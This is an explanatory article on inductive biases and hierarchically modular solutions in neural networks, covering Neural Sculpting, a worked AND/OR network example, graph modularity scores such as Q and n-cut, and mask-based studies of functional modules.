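# Neural Sculpting and Other Ways to Steer Neural Networks Toward Hierarchically Modular Solutions

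## What are inductive biases and hierarchically modular solutions?

Many different neural networks can fit the same training examples equally well. An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner more likely to reach some of these solutions than others. Some biases favour hierarchically modular solutions, in which separate parts of the network compute separate pieces of the task and later parts combine the results. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) proposed a method that removes as many units and connections as it can from a network during training without losing accuracy. The method then searches the remaining network for groups of units that match the parts of the task.

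### A small network, wired two ways

A unit holds one number. An edge connects one unit to another and multiplies the number it carries by a weight. Each unit adds up the numbers arriving on its edges, adds its own constant, and then usually applies a nonlinear function. A standard one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, with hidden layers between the inputs and the outputs. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018, *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*).

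Training usually starts from random weights. The training algorithm then repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. In its plain form, the loss depends only on the outputs, not on how the network computes them.

One example is a task with four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and four outputs: the AND and the OR of x1 and x2, and the AND and the OR of x3 and x4. AND gives 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one is. Patil and colleagues use a task with the same structure, in which two outputs depend only on the first pair of inputs and two depend only on the second. The table below gives two networks that solve the AND/OR task. Units a1 to a4 form the first hidden layer and b1 to b4 form the second. Every hidden unit applies ReLU to the sum shown.

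| Unit | Separate halves | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | x1 | 2·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 |
| a2 | x2 | x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 |
| a3 | x3 | x1 + x2 + 2·x3 + x4 |
| a4 | x4 | x1 + x2 + x3 + 2·x4 |
| b1 | a1 + a2 | 0.6·a1 + 0.6·a2 − 0.4·a3 − 0.4·a4 |
| b2 | a1 + a2 − 1 | 0.6·a1 + 0.6·a2 − 0.4·a3 − 0.4·a4 − 1 |
| b3 | a3 + a4 | −0.4·a1 − 0.4·a2 + 0.6·a3 + 0.6·a4 |
| b4 | a3 + a4 − 1 | −0.4·a1 − 0.4·a2 + 0.6·a3 + 0.6·a4 − 1 |
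| y1 (x1 AND x2) | b2 | b2 |
| y2 (x1 OR x2) | b1 − b2 | b1 − b2 |
| y3 (x3 AND x4) | b4 | b4 |
| y4 (x3 OR x4) | b3 − b4 | b3 − b4 |

Both networks have room for 48 edges. In the first, 18 edges have a weight other than zero and none of them crosses between the halves, so anyone could cut it down the middle and have two working networks. In the second, 38 edges are live, and the hidden layers are fully connected. Input x1 even has four routes to b3, a unit that serves only the second pair. The contributions along those routes are −0.8, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to zero. The wiring is a tangle and the answers are identical, for all sixteen possible inputs. (The last set of edges is still tidy, but one more blending layer would tangle those as well.)

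Some of this freedom is trivial. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their edges, leaves the function unchanged, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of d units has d! possible orderings, so each hidden layer here has 24. With ReLU, doubling everything coming into a unit and halving everything going out also leaves the function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free scaling factor per hidden unit, and notes that this rescaling fails for bends such as tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. Neither change matters for modularity, since two separate halves stay separate when their units are reordered or rescaled.

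Blending, by contrast, destroys the halves without changing the answers. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed how far this can go in two-layer linear networks, which have no bend. They could choose weights so that the hidden layer's responses to a set of items traced the outline of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

### What a bias chooses between

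Suppose the training data leave out one of the sixteen rows. That row has four outputs, each 0 or 1, so there are sixteen ways to fill it in, and all of them fit the data perfectly. The learner needs some other basis for choosing among them. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples, a definition quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025). Mitchell argued that consistency is never enough to pick a generalisation, so a learner needs some bias to generalise at all. But a particular bias isn't necessarily a good one. At least one of the consistent generalisations gets every new case wrong, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out, and a learner that picks it may be worse off than one that refuses to guess.

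Inductive biases can come from almost any part of the training set-up. Battaglia and colleagues mention the architecture, penalty terms in the loss, the order of the training examples and the optimisation algorithm. They also warn that a bias that does not suit the task can hurt performance by constraining the search too strongly.

With modularity, the choice is mostly between networks that compute the same function in different ways. Their outputs can differ on inputs outside the training data. For example, when x1 = −1, x2 = 1 and the other inputs are 0, a combination that isn't in the truth table, the network with separate halves outputs 1 for y2, while the blended network outputs 0.6.

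L2 regularisation, a common penalty, is one example of an inductive bias. It adds the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss. That sum is 18 for the separate halves and about 38 for the blended network, so in this example the penalty favours the modular solution. Patil and colleagues trained with a small L2 penalty throughout, but their ordinary networks with two or more hidden layers still showed no reliable separation between the halves, so this preference is evidently not enough. In linear networks, even the preference can disappear. Braun and colleagues proved that rotating the hidden layer of a smallest-weight solution, which blends its units, leaves the weights equally small overall. Most rotations would change what a ReLU network computes, so the proof does not directly apply to the networks here, but it is a good reason not to assume that small weights mean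 separate parts.

### Modules in the wiring and modules in the work

A structural module is a group of units with many or strong connections to each other and few or weak connections to units outside the group. It can be identified from the connections alone. A functional module is a part of a network that performs one function. To identify one, researchers have to intervene on the network by removing either that part or everything else, then testing what the network can still do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for functional modules among individual weights rather than whole units, on the grounds that two functions can share a unit without sharing the weights that compute them.

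The network with separate halves is modular in both senses. Deleting a1 can cause errors only in y1 and y2, and deleting a3 can cause errors only in y3 and y4, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. If we instead delete a1 from the blended network and set x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = x4 = 0, y1 comes out as 0 instead of 1. But y4 also comes out as 1 instead of 0, even though the correct value of y4 doesn't depend on x1.

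The blended network has no modules among the single units of its first hidden layer. The values of the first pair are still present, but they are spread over all four units in a combination from which the next layer can recover them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that this situation is common. In several kinds of network without specialised units, they found separable functions when they looked for combinations of units.

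A network's wiring can also be modular when its function is not. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two dense subnetworks with a controlled number of links and gave each its own image of a handwritten digit. The subnetworks specialised in their own digits only when the links were extremely few, even though the wiring still looked modular at moderate numbers. So "modular" on its own is ambiguous, and Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, report that the many fields that use the word have no universally agreed definition.

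### Describing the task as a graph

Sun and Guyon distinguish the modularity of a task from the modularity of the model that solves it. A task can divide into sub-tasks even when the network that solves it does not divide into modules. Comparing the two requires a description of the task that doesn't refer to the network, and Patil and colleagues use a function graph for this. Its input nodes have no incoming arrows. Each gate node computes AND or OR, or passes a value on unchanged. Arrows carry values between nodes, and some of them flip 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. Output nodes have no outgoing arrows, and the graph has no loops.

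A sub-function is a group of nodes in this graph that does one part of the task. Its nodes are densely linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest of the graph. In the example, x1 and x2 with their AND and OR gates make one sub-function, and x3 and x4 with theirs make another. These two are input-separable, which means they share no inputs.

So far the example has no hierarchy. To add one, let the task carry on from y1 to y4 and produce four new outputs:

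- y1 AND y3, which is 1 when all four inputs are 1
- y1 OR y3, which is 1 when at least one pair is complete
- y2 AND y4, which is 1 when neither pair is empty
- y2 OR y4, which is 1 when any input is 1

Each lower result now goes to two places. The paper defines a sub-function as reused when it has two or more outgoing edges, so both halves are reused. The network with separate halves can be extended to match by keeping the halves unchanged and adding two groups of units on top, one that takes in y1 and y3 and another that takes in y2 and y4. This is hierarchical modularity, in which modules at higher levels combine the outputs of modules below them. In their slides, Patil and colleagues give the example of learning to read, which progresses from letters to words to context.

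A task may have more than one correct function graph. In the example, the output "all four inputs are 1" can also be computed by first pairing x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. The output "at least one pair is complete" rules out that pairing as a shared lower level, because it is 1 when only x1 and x2 are on and would be 0 with the other pairs. With fewer outputs, there might be nothing to rule it out. Whether a network has found "the" structure of a task therefore depends partly on whether the task has only one.

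### Two kinds of reuse

The example uses the AND operation twice in its lower level, once on x1 and x2 and once on x3 and x4. Patil and colleagues do not count this repetition as reuse, because they define a sub-function as a set of operations together with specific inputs. They count reuse only when a single result, such as x1 AND x2, goes to several later places. The network needs to compute that result only once. It gets no such saving on the second AND, because the edges that compute the first one start at x1 and x2 and cannot be redirected to x3 and x4, so training has to learn the operation again.

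Csordás and colleagues tested this with addition. Their networks took four numbers and had to output the sum of the first two and the sum of the last two, both modulo 100. After training, the researchers froze the weights, searched for the ones needed for each sum, and found little overlap. Removing the weights for the first sum from a feedforward network, in which values flow only from input to output, cut accuracy on that sum to about 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at about 94%. A feedforward network may have no way to bring both pairs to the same adder, so they also fed it one pair at a time and tried a recurrent network, which runs the same weights at every time step and could have done the two sums in turn. The recurrent network still learned two separate adders.

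Some architectures are designed to reuse operations. A convolutional layer, for example, applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, as Battaglia and colleagues describe. Fully connected networks have no such built-in reuse, so a method for detecting reuse in them can at most find results that several later units share.

### Simon's watchmakers

Patil and colleagues trace the idea that complex tasks are hierarchical to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) defined a hierarchic system as one made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, down to some elementary level. He illustrated the advantage of hierarchy with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart at every interruption, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten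 parts and loses only the one in hand. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon concluded that so many complex systems are hierarchies because hierarchies have had time to evolve. Many of them are also "nearly decomposable", meaning that over short periods each subsystem behaves almost independently of the rest. This description fits structural modules fairly well. But Hora's advantage depends on finishing one stable piece before starting the next, and ordinary training adjusts all the weights of a network together. Simon's argument therefore gives much more reason to expect hierarchy in natural tasks than in the networks that have learned them.

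## What decides which solution a network learns, and why does it matter?

*Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks* (Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick, 2023) uses an arithmetic task in which several rules fit the basic training set. The intended rule is a² + ab modulo 7, meaning the remainder after division by 7. In all 1,000 basic training examples, a and b are equal, so the rules 2a², 2b² and a² + b² give the same answers as the intended rule. When a = 2 and b = 3, however, they give 1, 4 and 6, while the intended rule gives 3. If a network trains only on the 1,000 examples, its inductive biases decide what it outputs for 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues then added examples with unequal a and b, and measured a network's bias by how many of these it needed before it followed the intended rule.

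A suitable inductive bias can replace some training data. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, call biases "training data in disguise". A designer can introduce the same bias at different points. For example, to make an image classifier ignore where an object sits in the picture, a designer can use convolutional layers with pooling, average the network's predictions over shifted copies of each image, or train on shifted copies.

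### Architecture, initial weights and practice on other tasks

Architecture is the best-known source of bias. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how much architecture still matters when the initial weights suit the task. They compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a gated memory) and transformers, which use attention to pass information between positions in the input. They tested each architecture with 16 combinations of depth and width.

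The researchers prepared these networks by meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks in order to learn new ones faster. Their method, Meta-SGD, adjusts the initial weights until one update on a few examples of a new task lets the network do well on the rest of that task. They meta-trained 430 models and, for comparison, trained the same architectures from random weights with up to 200 ordinary updates. One test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. The networks were given five examples of each of 20 characters and then had to classify new examples of those characters, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

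| Architecture | Random start, 200 updates | Meta-learned start, 1 update | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

With meta-learned initial weights, even the fully connected network did slightly better than a convolutional network with random initial weights. On a simpler task, learning concepts such as "red and striped" from 15 examples, the meta-trained networks all scored between 95.5% and 96.5%, whatever their architecture. But architecture still mattered when the practice tasks were less like the test, as the last column shows. And every architecture failed badly when the networks practised modular arithmetic with moduli up to 20 and were then tested on moduli from 21 to 40.

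Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network has to generalise far beyond its practice tasks. But Meta-SGD also learns how far and in which direction each weight should move, so the results can't be attributed to the initial weights alone. The experiment compared only outputs, so it doesn't show whether a fully connected network and a convolutional one reached their answers in the same way.

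Meta-learning, or training across many tasks, can greatly reduce the data a network needs to learn new ones. Bencomo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network with meta-learned weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture without those weights needed about 20,000. But according to Zhang and colleagues, meta-learning requires a large collection of related tasks and still doesn't guarantee the intended bias.

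### Penalties and optimisers

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) studies how a penalty on the weights affects small transformers. The task has eight symbols, each standing for a fixed random reshuffling of 16 keys. The input is a key and two symbols, and the right answer is where the key ends up after both reshufflings. Of the 64 possible symbol pairs, 45 appear in training. A network can memorise those 45 pairs separately, or it can learn the eight reshufflings and apply one after the other. Both approaches fit the training data, but only the second works on the other 19 pairs.

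The deciding factor was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much like the L2 penalty. Without it, accuracy on the new pairs stayed between 13% and 17%, whatever the size of the initial weights. A moderate amount raised accuracy to 90% in the best case, but three times as much lowered it again unless the initial weights were small. Applying weight decay only during the first or last quarter of training left accuracy at 15%, while applying it only during a quarter in the middle worked about as well as applying it throughout.

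The size of the initial weights also affected which solution a network learned. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) linked it to whether a transformer composes or memorises, and later work recommended small initial weights. Ali found moderate initial weights more reliable. All 12 runs with them learned to compose, compared with 8 of 12 with smaller weights.

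These results may not carry over to other tasks. Ali found no critical period for weight decay in modular arithmetic, and no schedule that worked on a standard test of composing commands. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports a network that learned modular addition perfectly with no weight decay. Composing two reshufflings correctly makes it more plausible that a network has a separate part for each, but doesn't prove it.

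The optimiser, or training algorithm, is a less obvious source of bias. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from identical initial weights on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Two common optimisers, SGD and AdamW, treat each weight more or less separately, while a third, Shampoo, also estimates how changing one weight alters the best change to another. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and their hidden units' responses varied along fewer independent directions.

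Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimiser that favours sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's current size, so small weights barely move unless moving them is the only way to reduce the loss. They argue that adding an ordinary penalty to the loss couldn't reproduce this effect exactly.

### Equal scores, different networks

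The choice and order of training data can affect a network in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a small, partly trained language model with about a billion parameters. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single source, which was about 1% of the amount the model had already trained on. One copy got web pages, for example, and another got safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then went through the same fine-tuning on example instructions.

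At that point the web and safety copies were within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The researchers then trained both copies on the same human-style preferences between answers. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 points, and the safety copy's by 24. When the researchers instead trained them to find greatest common divisors, both learned the arithmetic equally well. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 17 points, however, and the safety copy's by only 6.

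Lu and colleagues trained two copies on the same web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe prompts, refusal fell by 35 points in the copy that got the safety text last and by 51 points in the copy that got it first. So the copies with matching scores differed in some way that affected their later behavior. The effect almost disappeared when the extra text followed four trillion tokens of earlier training, so it may not hold for much larger training runs. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests.

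Researchers had seen a similar problem in models that differed only by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual kind of test. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up which found that runs using syntax and runs relying on shared words lay in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

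D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

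Chance may matter less in larger language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a simple repeated sequence, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds drew closer together late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

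But networks with matching outputs can still differ inside, as the two AND/OR networks do. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with small networks that draw the same symmetrical skull by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. In one network, the internal responses have the same symmetry as the picture. Conventional training usually produces unrelated but entangled pathways for the two sides instead, and changing the weights reveals the entanglement.

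### Why prefer the modular solution?

Even if both networks draw the same skull, a common reason to prefer the tidier one is that people could understand and control it more easily. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suggest that interpretability "may become much easier" if a network splits into smaller modules, and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) expresses a similar hope.

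One argument for modular solutions is that people could study the modules one at a time. A network with 20 binary inputs has 1,048,576 input combinations. If it has two separate halves with ten inputs each, an engineer can test each half on 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 in total. But even a few connections between the halves could cause errors that appear only for particular combinations of inputs across both, and testing each half separately would miss them.

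Modules could also make faults easier to locate. Suppose the extended AND/OR network gives the wrong answer for "all four inputs are 1". An engineer can check y1 and y3, the results for the two pairs, to see whether the fault is in one of the lower modules or in the module that combines them. This works only if the engineer can find the intermediate results in the network and knows what they should be. The function graph gives the correct values here, but nobody has a complete one for a language model.

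Finally, an engineer might want to change one function without affecting the others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts job candidates by protected characteristics. Ideally, someone could remove the part that does this and keep the rest. This requires functional modules, and modular wiring alone isn't enough, as Béna and Goodman's networks showed. Reuse makes a hierarchical solution more efficient, but it also makes selective editing harder. In the extended network, y1 contributes both to "all four inputs are 1" and to "at least one pair is complete". Repairing a fault in y1 helps both outputs, but changing y1 for the sake of one also changes the other.

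### Objections

A module may itself be opaque. *NeurCAM* (2024) follows earlier work in treating modularity as only one of three requirements for an interpretable model. The other two are sparsity and simulability, which means that a person can work through the whole decision mentally. A module of 10,000 densely connected units would be neither sparse nor simulable. In a hierarchical network, it may be possible to divide such a module again, but not indefinitely. In the half of the AND/OR network that handles x1 and x2, for example, unit b2 contributes to both the AND and the OR, so the two operations don't have fully separate parts. Engineers can still test, remove or replace a module without understanding its insides, so modularity would keep much of its value for controlling a network, though less of its value for understanding one.

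The network's modules may also not match the parts a person would choose. Pascanu and colleagues discuss move 37 in a match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Observers called AlphaGo's move alien. Humans split hard problems into sub-goals partly because their memory and computing capacity are limited, and the move served no sub-goal that people could recognise. One answer is to search for modules without specifying in advance what they should be, as Patil and colleagues do. Someone must still work out what each module does, and a neat explanation may be misleading. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model from eight random seeds, which produced three models that were clearly worse at predicting text, and warns that such broken models can look deceptively legible.

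Forcing a network into modules could also make it less accurate. Pascanu and colleagues accept that solutions built from reusable parts may perform worse on a fixed objective, so ordinary training does little to favor them. But they expect such solutions to adapt faster and cope better with new situations. D'Amour and colleagues, however, suggest that better biases need not reduce ordinary test performance, because many different predictors already do equally well. This applies to modularity only if at least one of those predictors is modular and training can reach it. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* offers some encouragement, since its methods made small fully connected networks easier to divide, with little loss of accuracy.

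Pascanu and colleagues argue that every training method already has biases, chosen or not, so it is better to choose them deliberately. This is their reply to the more basic objection that the data alone should determine the structure. Goyal and Bengio note that even good biases may help less when data are plentiful. But more data can't help choose between the two AND/OR networks, because both already give the same outputs for the whole truth table.

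## Do ordinary networks contain modules, and how is that measured?

Ordinary training often produces some modularity, but the amount depends on how it is measured. The wiring of trained networks usually divides into groups only slightly better than chance would predict. Removing weights reveals clearer separation between sub-functions, though not for every task. Tests of single units can miss this separation.

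### Scoring a division of the wiring

Structural measures treat a network as a graph, with units as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A good division of the units into groups keeps most of the edges inside the groups. But counting those edges isn't enough, because a single group containing every unit would get a perfect score.

The physicist Mark Newman's modularity measure, Q, deals with this by subtracting the number of edges that chance would put inside the groups. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, use Q to measure how separate two parts of a network are. Béna and Goodman write it for one-way connections as

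Q = (1/M) × the sum of (Aij − Pij) over all pairs i, j in the same group.

M is the number of edges, and Aij is 1 if there is an edge between i and j and 0 otherwise. Pij is the chance of finding that edge after a random rewiring in which every unit keeps its number of connections. For two-way edges, the formula is simpler. Each group contributes the share of all edges that lie inside it minus the square of its share of all edge ends, and Q is the sum of these contributions.

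*Clusterability in Neural Networks* scores a division of a network into groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut, which is lower for better divisions. The n-cut is the sum, over all groups, of the weight of the edges leaving the group divided by the total weight of the edge ends attached to the group's units. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to its weight, the probability that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups.

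An example network has six points, A to F. A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one edge joins C to D. The network's 7 edges have 14 ends.

| Division | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | (3/7 − (7/14)²) + (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36 | 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29 |
| AB and CDEF | (1/7 − (4/14)²) + (4/7 − (10/14)²) = 0.12 | 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.70 |
| All six together | 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0 | 0/14 = 0 |

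Both measures score the two triangles better than the lopsided split. The n-cut can only compare divisions into the same number of groups, because one big group always scores a perfect 0, as the last row shows. Q doesn't have this problem, but its maximum depends on the number of groups. For g equal groups it can't exceed 1 − 1/g, so the best possible score for two groups is 0.5.

The AND/OR networks give the expected results if we cut both down the middle and use the absolute size of each weight. The network with separate halves has a Q of 0.5 and an n-cut of 0, while the blended network has a Q of 0.17 and an n-cut of 0.66. But if we divide everything coming into the blended network's second hidden layer by ten and multiply everything going out by ten, Q rises to 0.40 and the n-cut falls to 0.21. With ReLU units, this rescaling doesn't change the network's outputs. The scores change because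 the last set of edges, which is neatly separated, now outweighs the more mixed ones. Both scores therefore depend partly on the scale of the weights, which is unrelated to modularity.

### Do trained networks divide better than shuffled ones?

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for all but small networks, so *Clusterability in Neural Networks* uses an approximation called spectral clustering. The algorithm turns the graph into a matrix and computes a few of its eigenvectors, which give every unit a set of coordinates. Units that are strongly connected to each other tend to get similar coordinates, and the algorithm groups units that lie close together. The researchers usually set the number of groups to 12.

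They compared trained networks with untrained ones and with shuffled copies. A shuffled copy has the same weights in each layer but in random places, so it keeps the network's sparsity and its mixture of large and small weights. It also keeps each layer's overall scale, which removes much of the rescaling problem.

In one set of small networks that classified handwritten digits, pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.0 to 7.1. But shuffled copies of the pruned networks averaged 7.4, so most of the improvement came from having fewer edges.

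The main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, from which the researchers pruned 90% of the weights. In one check, they varied the number of groups and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The table gives the results for handwritten digits. Each percentage is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, which is the chance that an edge leads out of its group. Dropout is a common technique that switches off random units during training.

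| Groups | Dropout | Trained networks | Shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | Yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | No | 65% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | Yes | 60% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | No | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | Yes | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |

The difference is very consistent but small. Even in the most modular case, 46% of the connection weight attached to a typical group leads out of it, so these groups are far less separate than the halves of the AND/OR example. When the networks were divided into only two groups, none did significantly better than its shuffled copies.

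The task made some difference. The researchers put two digits side by side in one image and trained some networks to give the last digit of their sum. Other networks were given two digits of the same class and trained to name that class. Adding should favour processing the two halves separately, and the adding networks' n-cuts were further below those of their shuffled copies than the other networks' were. But in absolute terms, the adding networks' n-cuts were no lower.

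Results for convolutional networks were mixed. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers each divided better than nearly all of their shuffled copies. Small convolutional networks trained with pruning divided no better than their shuffled copies, and a medium-sized network usually did no better unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning.

The n-cut can also make a network look more modular than it is. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty scored close to zero because a few units were almost disconnected from the rest, which remained as interconnected as before. The researchers retrained these networks until the score was clearly above zero, which is a reasonable fix but required them to judge which scores to believe.

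### Finding the weights behind a sub-task

None of these scores measures what a group of units does. To find out, Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network's weights and train a mask over them. Each weight i has an adjustable number li, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1/(1 + e^(−li)). The probability starts at 0.9. At each step, the computer randomly keeps each weight or sets it to zero according to its probability, then runs the network on one sub-task. It adjusts the numbers li to reduce the error plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the li, which favors removing weights the sub-task doesn't need. The random choice has no slope to follow, so the adjustment uses the slope of a smooth approximation. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

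Researchers can then test the network with only the chosen weights, or with all the others. If α is too small, the mask keeps useless weights, and two sub-tasks appear to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask discards weights that the network needs. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the whole task, raised α until accuracy started to drop, and then lowered it slightly.

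Their double-addition networks learned a separate adder for each of two identical sums. They also ran the opposite test, in which one network added or multiplied two numbers, modulo 100, through the same input and output units, with an extra input specifying the operation. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights cut addition accuracy to 13% and left multiplication at 69%. Removing the multiplication weights cut multiplication to 17% but also cut addition to 20%, so the result is only half of a double dissociation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two shared many weights in the input and output layers. In a recurrent network, removing either set of weights left both operations at 6% or below.

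The two identical operations with separate inputs shared almost no weights, while the two different operations with the same inputs shared quite a lot. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on whether the operations are alike. They suggest this is because reusing an adder requires the network to carry new numbers to it in the right format. Ordinary weights have to both move and transform information, so learning a second adder may be easier than learning to route numbers to the first.

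They found a similar lack of sharing in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained the networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs still appeared in combinations. If a network had a general rule for "twice", a mask trained on the restricted set should have preserved it. But in one network the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and the remaining network did badly on combinations with "jump". The network had apparently learned weights for particular combinations.

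Csordás and colleagues tested whether masks can detect sharing by editing a double-addition network by hand so that both sums had to use the same hidden layers. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

A more serious weakness is that a mask finds one set of weights that can do a task, but not necessarily the only one. In one variant, they left the double-addition network's input and output layers whole and removed the weights for one sum from the hidden layers only. The network still got about 90% on both sums, so it seems to have had redundant ways to compute the same answer.

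### Sub-functions inside a single task

In those arithmetic tasks, each sub-task had its own answer. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for sub-functions that a network would use only as steps towards one answer. Each example had four images, and the network had to pick the odd one out. In one version, three of the images showed two shapes, one inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn what a correct image looks like as a whole.

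The researchers trained one mask for each condition. They then tested the networks on examples where the odd image failed only "inside" or only "touching". If the network has separate parts, the "inside" weights on their own should do better on the "inside" examples, and the rest of the network should do worse on them than on the "touching" ones.

The experiments tested image networks on three pairs of conditions (inside and touching, inside and number of shapes, number and touching) and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on grammatical agreement. Every subnetwork, when kept alone, did better on its own condition than on the other, but removing subnetworks gave less consistent results. In the image network ResNet50, removal separated both conditions in the inside-and-number task, only touching in the number-and-touching task, and neither condition in the inside-and-touching task. In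 BERT-Small, the effect of removal was significant for three of the four sub-functions.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that networks often break tasks into parts without special encouragement, though usually not perfectly. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks can fail to share parts, since a network can have separate parts for "inside" and "touching" without reusing either one elsewhere.

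Pretraining on general text made the separation in BERT-Small more reliable, while comparable pretraining made no clear difference in the image networks. Lepori and colleagues also pruned the three ResNet50 networks trained on number and touching, removing weights after training. The results hardly changed, so pruning did not make the networks more modular in this test.

This evidence has two limits. Researchers must name the sub-functions before they can look for them. Lepori and colleagues also searched 24 combinations of mask settings and chose the one that gave the clearest separation after the subnetwork was removed, provided the subnetwork did its own job well. They ran the search on separate validation data, but choosing settings this way still favours finding modules.

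### Could a mask create the skill it finds?

Earlier researchers had shown that a network with random, untrained weights can perform well when a mask removes some of them. A network has millions of weights, so some subset may perform the task by chance. A subnetwork that works on its own is therefore weak evidence that the full network ever used it.

Lepori and colleagues tested this by training masks on random networks. They found subnetworks that could evaluate one condition but not the other, so the objection holds for the test that keeps only the subnetwork. When they removed the subnetwork instead, random versions of ResNet50 fell to chance on everything, and random versions of BERT-Small often showed the reverse of the expected pattern. This is unsurprising, since a random network has little ability to lose, but it means that most of the real evidence comes from the removal test.

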